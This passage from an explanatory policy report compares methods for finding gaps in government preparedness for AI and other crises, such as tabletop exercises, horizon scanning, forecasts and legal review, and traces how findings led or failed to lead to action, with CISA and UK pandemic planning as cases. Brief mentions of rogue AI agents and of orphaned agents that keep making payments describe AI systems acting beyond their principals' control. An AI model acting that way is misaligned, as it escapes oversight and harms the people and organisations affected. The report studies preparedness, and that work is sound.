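|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40 per cent |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30 per cent |
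| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Restricting how people deploy AI | About a fifth |

Governments seem better prepared to notice an attack than to respond to one. The weakness in international arrangements fits with what players in Europe and North America wanted, and it strengthens that finding because it comes from a method that didn't use an invented crisis.

But the audit would be a poor guide to the minister's legal powers. The World Internet Conference counted only rules that address or mention AI and left out general cybersecurity law. Against criminals with an open-weight model, a government would probably rely first on ordinary computer-crime law, police powers and emergency powers over infrastructure, which need not mention AI. A low grade can also mean only that the researchers found no public evidence, as would be expected if a country's crisis plans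 are secret. Nobody has yet shown that countries with high grades handle AI incidents better.

### The methods side by side

The time needed varies greatly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while members of the conservation scan look for issues over several months.

| Method | What it answers | Output | Time and cost | Evidence of accuracy | Typical blind spot |
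|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | What would officials lack in this crisis? | Missing plans, powers and information | Two hours a run in RAND's format, plus preparation | Role-play with opposing sides predicts decisions well; little evidence on finding gaps | Slow problems and anything outside the story |
| Horizon-scanning panel | What has nobody prepared for? | Shortlist of issues | Months of searching; up to £9,000 a year for the conservation scan, without experts' time | Hit rate of 33 or 73 per cent for one list; misses not counted | Familiar problems and issues no panellist has met |
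| Scenario set | Would a policy work in different futures? | Several descriptions of the future | More than 70 experts for the UK's first set | Hard to score without numerical predictions | Likelihood, and who does what |
| Capability matrix | What must a government be able to do in many crises? | Ranked capabilities | 1,820 cells for each rater | None yet | Legal authority and timing |
| Forecast | How likely is a defined event, and when? | Probabilities and ranges | About 44 minutes per expert per survey | Many scored results; mostly too slow on AI progress | Questions nobody asked |
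| Early-warning indicators | When should a government act? | Measures with thresholds | Expert workshops, then constant monitoring | Little for AI | Data that companies keep to themselves |
| Incident database | What has already gone wrong? | Records of public cases | Constant collection | Single cases are checkable; coverage is unknown | Unreported or unrecognised cases |
| Legal review | Who may act today? | Powers, their holders and their limits | Lawyers' time in each country | Checkable against the law, though courts may disagree | Whether anyone can use the power in practice |
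| Readiness audit | Which arrangements are publicly visible? | Grades by country and topic | Up to 130 facts per country | Checkable evidence; no known link to performance | Secret plans and general laws |

The evidence column does not rank the methods. Forecasts have recorded errors because forecasters make claims that can be checked against events, whereas the capability matrix has none only because nobody has tested it.

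### Which to combine, and in what order

With no head-to-head trial to go by, any recommended order is an inference from what each method needs and what it leaves out.

For the open-weight question, the lawyers should probably go first. Their work costs little compared with the time of a dozen senior officials, and it prevents a false finding that the government lacks a power it already has. But the organisers should keep the lawyers' list from the players until the second turn. If the player responsible for a power doesn't know that it exists, the government has found a gap in information that reading the statutes would not reveal.

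The tabletop exercise comes next, ideally run once under Slow Burn and once under Open Frontier. If players want the same thing in both, the case for it depends less on guessing how AI will develop. Incident records can help the organisers make the attack realistic. Afterwards, the lawyers should look again at whatever the players said was missing.

Forecasts and indicators work best after the exercise has produced specific events to ask about. A forecaster can then estimate how soon criminals are likely to run a whole campaign on an open-weight model, and officials can choose a test that would show it has happened. A capability matrix is worth the effort mainly for a central department that has to divide one budget among several kinds of crisis, and a ministry with one urgent problem can do without it.

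A ministry that does not yet have a question should start by convening a scanning panel and reviewing incident records. It can then use scenarios to see which of the resulting issues would matter in several futures before paying for lawyers and an exercise.

Researchers have already combined some of these methods. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate estimates of cybercrime under slow and rapid AI progress, adding the numbers that scenarios usually lack. Researchers in the capability pilot checked their crises against the UK's five futures and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of them. These projects show that the methods can be combined, but neither tested whether doing so led to better decisions.

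If there is money for only two methods, a legal review and a tabletop exercise are probably the best pair for this question, because the review covers what the law allows and the exercise shows what officials manage to do with it. Both could also be done in a few days if the attacks had already started, whereas a scanning panel or new scenarios would come far too late.

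## What happens after a gap has been found?

No official appears to have publicly traced a law, a budget or a new office to any of the AI crisis exercises or expert panels. The clearest result so far is a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote after two tabletop exercises. Britain's longer record of pandemic planning shows how a finding can fail to lead to action.

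A finding can stall at several points. Someone must recommend a fix, a government must accept it, perhaps in a weaker form, and officials must carry out what they promised. No one can check whether the gap has closed until these steps are done. It has closed if the missing power, plan or information now exists and would work in a crisis.

Governments tend to report on the promised actions, because these are easy to mark as done. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) marked as "closed" a recommendation to simplify the structures for emergency planning, citing a single ministerial committee and changes in how departments oversee each risk. These changes are real, but they don't show that the new structures would work better in an emergency. The prime minister also set up the committee in July 2024, the month the Inquiry reported, so he may have decided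 on it independently of the report.

### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA ran its exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its programme for working with companies and foreign governments. The first lasted four hours and involved dozens of AI experts, according to SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency wanted to see how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what information they and governments need from each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the playbook, which let CISA look for faults before publishing it.

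The playbook came out on 14 January 2025, two weeks after its end-of-2024 target. That is quick for a government document. But CISA (2025) described the playbook's processes as voluntary and said they could help protect organisations "if adopted", so the playbook does not require companies to share anything.

Even simple advice often goes unused. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of civil contingencies, told British peers that many businesses choose not to take basic precautions such as firewalls and software updates (National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). There appears to be no public evidence on whether CISA's playbook has led companies to share more about AI incidents.

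In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas, who took part in the exercise, praised it but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. A cloud provider, a company that sells AI software and a security vendor hold different data and face different risks. A company may also be in the same collaborative group as its customers, suppliers and competitors. Within government, the Department of Justice and the Department of Defense have different powers and missions. The blogger suggested asking what each organisation lacks and what would make it willing to share. The answers may show that organisations stay silent because sharing seems riskier, not because they lack a channel.

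This criticism also applies to the European and Canadian exercises, whose players wanted better information from developers. A developer that discovers criminals misusing its model may keep quiet because it fears a lawsuit, fears losing a customer, or doesn't know which details the government needs. Legal protection might solve the first problem and a standard form might solve the third, but a new mailing list would solve neither. If an after-action report records only "poor information sharing", officials have to guess which remedy to try.

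CISA then lost many of the people who would have used the playbook. In July 2025, a contract with the technology firm ICF lapsed, cutting the number of the firm's contractors at JCDC from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. JCDC had few federal staff of its own and relied on contractors to arrange meetings, write memos and maintain relations with other agencies. CISA said it was acting to avoid any effect on operations, but did not explain how. The problem was now partly a shortage of staff, because a company that follows the playbook still needs someone in government to read its report and pass on the warning.

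By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The administration had proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs, although CISA's acting director told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people. Local governments lost another source of cyber warnings when the MS-ISAC centre lost its federal funding and thousands of members (Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*).

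CISA has since tried to rebuild its partnerships. In July 2026, it set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for sharing information with infrastructure operators (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In October, it promised deeper partnerships in a new strategic plan (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). But CISA was absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force, and experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). It is therefore unclear which body a company should call first in an AI emergency.

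### Why influence is hard to trace

A government can act on an exercise without mentioning it. An official who has played Robot Insurgency might write a better emergency plan a year later and never credit RAND. The lack of a public link between the exercises and later policy is therefore only weak evidence that the exercises had no influence.

A resemblance between a finding and a later policy is also weak evidence that the finding led to the policy. RAND's players wanted plans for AI agents acting on their own, and in October 2026 three US agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). But such incidents had already happened by then, so officials had reason to write guidance even without the game. Convincing evidence would be a government document that names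 the exercise and explains what officials changed because of it.

Real emergencies may be more persuasive than advice. Hargreaves told the peers that "the emergency itself is the signal to people", who may ignore any amount of advice beforehand. Businesses began inviting him to many more events after cyberattacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. He also said the decision to give the Cabinet Office a larger role in planning for the worst risks came after Covid.

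### Cygnus, a warning that did not reach everyone

In 2016, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a deadly influenza pandemic. Its final report found that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local government. Councils could hardly correct weaknesses in their own plans without knowing what the exercise had found.

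The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) covers what followed such exercises under the heading "A lack of action". According to the law firm Harper Macleod, the Inquiry blamed the inaction on poor institutional memory and partly on a lack of openness. Poor memory is a particular danger when the next emergency comes years later, because the officials who took part have changed jobs and their successors may not know about the exercise.

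Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise, was about influenza, so acting on all its lessons would not have made the country ready for Covid-19. But some preparations are useful in any pandemic, and the government had more than three years to make them.

### What the government did with the Inquiry's advice

The Inquiry recommended red teams that would include scientific, economic and social experts and ask "what if" questions, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Under the recommendation, which the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) quotes in full, the teams should come from outside government and the Civil Service.

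In January 2025, the UK government promised a stronger central red-teaming capability but did not mention outsiders (Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). That omission matters because the Covid Inquiry wanted red teams to counter groupthink. Officials from another department may bring useful expertise, but they share many of the same advisers, habits and career incentives.

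The table compares four recommendations with what the government promised and did. It draws on the government's 2025 update, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), and the summary of the Inquiry's deadlines in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024).

| The Inquiry recommended | The government promised | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
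| Red teams from outside government | A central capability led by the Government Office for Science | One national assessment red-teamed; wider capability due in autumn 2026 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | A pandemic exercise in 2025, then a large national exercise every year until 2030, on any subject | Pandemic exercise complete; home-defence exercise planned for 2027 |
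| A report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six | Reports on the largest exercises, which could take up to 12 months | Report on the 2025 exercise expected in winter 2026 |
| An independent statutory body | No new body, but expert panels with outside chairs | Pilot complete; full programme apparently not yet running |

The government acted on all four subjects, but in each case it promised something different from what the Inquiry had recommended. A progress report that tracks only the government's promises would hide this difference. The government says it tracks its commitments to the Inquiry on a dashboard, and such a tool is most informative if it also lists what the government declined to do.

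Outsiders could detect some delays only because there were deadlines. The panels were due to begin work in April 2026, but three months later the Cabinet Office was still describing a pilot held "ahead of launching the full programme".

### Pegasus and the pandemic strategy

The 2025 exercise, Pegasus, is the clearest case of findings reaching a national policy. It involved central departments, the devolved governments, local responders, businesses, charities and academics over three main exercise days between September and November. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

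The government had planned to publish its pandemic strategy in autumn 2025, after using interim findings from Pegasus. It published the strategy in March 2026 and said that the first findings had informed it. Using interim findings was sensible because officials could change the strategy before they finished writing up the exercise. However, outsiders will find it hard to tell which parts of the strategy came from Pegasus until the full report appears. The Inquiry's timetable would have required that report by February 2026.

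A strategy is also only a plan to close gaps. This one covers the years to 2030. A later exercise would have to test whether, for example, central and local officials share information faster than they did in Pegasus.

### The red team that reported in private

The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal review of how well the government could respond if its "reasonable worst-case scenarios" came true. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated function red-teamed it, with support from the Government Office for Science. The sessions covered all 23 response capabilities in the assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is now "actively addressing the systemic findings", but its account of the red-teaming does not list the findings or name the red-teamers.

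Outsiders can therefore confirm that the government did roughly what it had promised, but not that the red team was effective. If the red team found forty weaknesses and departments fixed the thirty easiest but left the ten most dangerous, the Cabinet Office could truthfully publish the same sentence as it would if departments had fixed the most dangerous ten first. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the red team missed something obvious, or whether a department rejected a sound criticism because the remedy was expensive.

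The assessment also depends on the scenarios behind it, and the Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on reasonable worst-case scenarios. If the scenario is wrong, a department can score well and still be unprepared, as happened when planners concentrated on influenza. A red team can catch this only if it is allowed to challenge the scenario as well as the department's answers. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk assessment so that it considers several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

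Insiders have one advantage in that they can see classified plans and question the people who wrote them. An outside team with security clearance could do the same, and the Inquiry's recommendation would require roughly that.

### Deciding in advance what would prompt action

A scanning panel's findings are even easier to leave unused, because most describe something that has not yet become a problem. An organisation may reasonably decide to wait, but then forget to look again. As a remedy, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, tried having organisations state beforehand what would change their minds.

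Twelve conservation organisations assessed the fifteen issues from the first yearly scan. Each rated the issues for impact on its own work, from 1 to 3, and for urgency, from 1 (no plan even to follow the issue) to 6 (already committed to act). Only 7 per cent of the urgency ratings were 6. The organisations then saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. For eight issues, a substantial proportion of organisations raised their planned response. The trial could not show whether they had learned something from the others or merely followed them.

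Finally, they named triggers that would lead them to reconsider:

- Synthetic meat: a large fall in production costs, or a fall in livestock farmers' incomes (Butterfly Conservation).
- Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere: a government or company starts releasing them (Royal Society for the Protection of Birds).
- Environmental data from mobile phones: an app that can identify difficult species, such as bats from their calls (Natural England).
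- Artificial life: a "noticeable" contribution to how ecosystems function (Joint Nature Conservation Committee).

The second and third are good triggers because people would largely agree on whether they had happened. Two scientists could disagree for years about whether the fourth had happened, because it depends on what counts as noticeable.

The ratings also show that a correct warning does not always lead to a response. Only a quarter of the organisations intended to work on microplastic pollution, which later became a widespread concern. This was not necessarily a mistake, because they had limited money and other issues were more pressing. Triggers are useful in this situation because they ensure that somebody will review the decision to wait.

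Sutherland and colleagues warned that busy leaders might not put resources behind even the issues they ranked highly. They wanted someone to check later whether the organisations had acted. Two large global organisations declined to take part because assessing every issue against all their interests was impractical.

An AI regulator could use the same method for the invented panel's issue of orphaned agents, which keep making payments after their company has closed. It might decide against a new rule for now but promise to publish a draft within six months if it confirms ten such cases in a year. It would also have to name the person who counts the cases and require somebody to report them, because otherwise the count could stay at zero while the problem grew.

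The UK Cabinet Office has an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it takes over leadership of the response. Players in the FlowGPT exercises wanted a similar threshold for AI-enabled cyberattacks. But the plans are internal, so outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are clear enough to use.

### Owners, panels and repeat exercises

A recommendation addressed to "the government" gives no official a reason to start work on it. This can be fixed by naming one owner, a deadline and the evidence that would show success. For the missing crisis threshold, a ministry could make its head of cyber policy responsible for agreeing on one by June. The evidence of success would be that a new group of players, facing a different cyber crisis, finds the threshold and uses it without a long argument about what it means.

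People disagree about whether the owner should be a dedicated body or an existing department. The Canadian workshop proposed a dedicated government office for AI. British ministers prefer to leave each risk with the department that knows the sector, and Security Minister Angela Eagle told peers that a separate body would have to prepare for everything without the specialist knowledge. Hargreaves made a related argument about local emergency planning, saying that existing bodies would pass their responsibilities to any new one the government created.

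Their argument is stronger for a flood than for an AI crisis, which might involve the departments for technology, energy, health and defence on the same day. The Cabinet Office now leads jointly with a department on risks this broad. Joint leadership can reproduce the original problem if each leader expects the other to act, so the two need to agree who takes each decision.

Independent panels can check on the owners. In the British design, the Cabinet Office instructs the UK Resilience Academy, a training organisation, to convene experts under an outside chair. The panel reads plans, interviews officials and makes recommendations, which the government intends to publish with an account of what it did in response. This is close to the follow-up record that the AI exercises lack. But the Cabinet Office is partly responsible for the plans it asks the panels to scrutinise, and a later government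 could easily abolish the panels because they have no basis in law. The panels will also examine one risk at a time, so they might not reach AI for years.

An outsider with official standing can secure some follow-up through a much simpler process. In March 2025, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote to the responsible minister about the government's response (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025)). The minister agreed to her request for a summer update on how the government was carrying out its commitments (Cabinet Office's *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025)), and the update appeared in July. Usually, nobody has the authority to write such a letter after an AI exercise.

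Repeating an exercise is the most direct test of whether a gap has closed, provided that the organisers change the scenario. Otherwise, officials can pass by preparing only for the original crisis. A second FlowGPT exercise might therefore still require a threshold but replace the cyberattack with AI-assisted fraud against banks.

### Candour or publication?

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A list of undefended systems would help an attacker. Officials may also admit confusion more readily if they will not be quoted in the press, and a company may describe a security failure only if its competitors will not hear of it. Participants who are all protecting their reputations could find fewer gaps, although there is little direct evidence of how much publication reduces candour.

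Secrecy can also keep findings from the people who need to act on them, as it did with Cygnus, and nobody outside government can press for a remedy to a problem they don't know about. The Inquiry therefore wanted exercise reports, action plans and emergency plans in a single archive open to everyone involved in emergency preparedness across the UK. In mid-2025, the government was still testing ways to build a repository for exercises. It has promised to publish the lessons of its largest exercises unless it has "justifiable reasons not to", such as national security. That exception is necessary, but if the department that ran the exercise decides when it applies, the department could also use it to withhold embarrassing findings.

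Organisers can resolve most of the conflict between secrecy and accountability by separating what people said from what the government will do. They can keep the discussion and technical details confidential but publish each recommendation with its owner, deadline and current status. An attacker would learn very little from "By March, the energy ministry will agree a procedure for isolating a compromised data centre", but a member of parliament could use it to ask in April whether the procedure exists. If even the recommendation is too sensitive to publish, the full report can go to the local bodies and companies that must act on it, and to an auditor or parliamentary committee with security clearance. The public would then have to trust the auditor or committee, but would no longer depend solely on the word of the department whose plan had failed.
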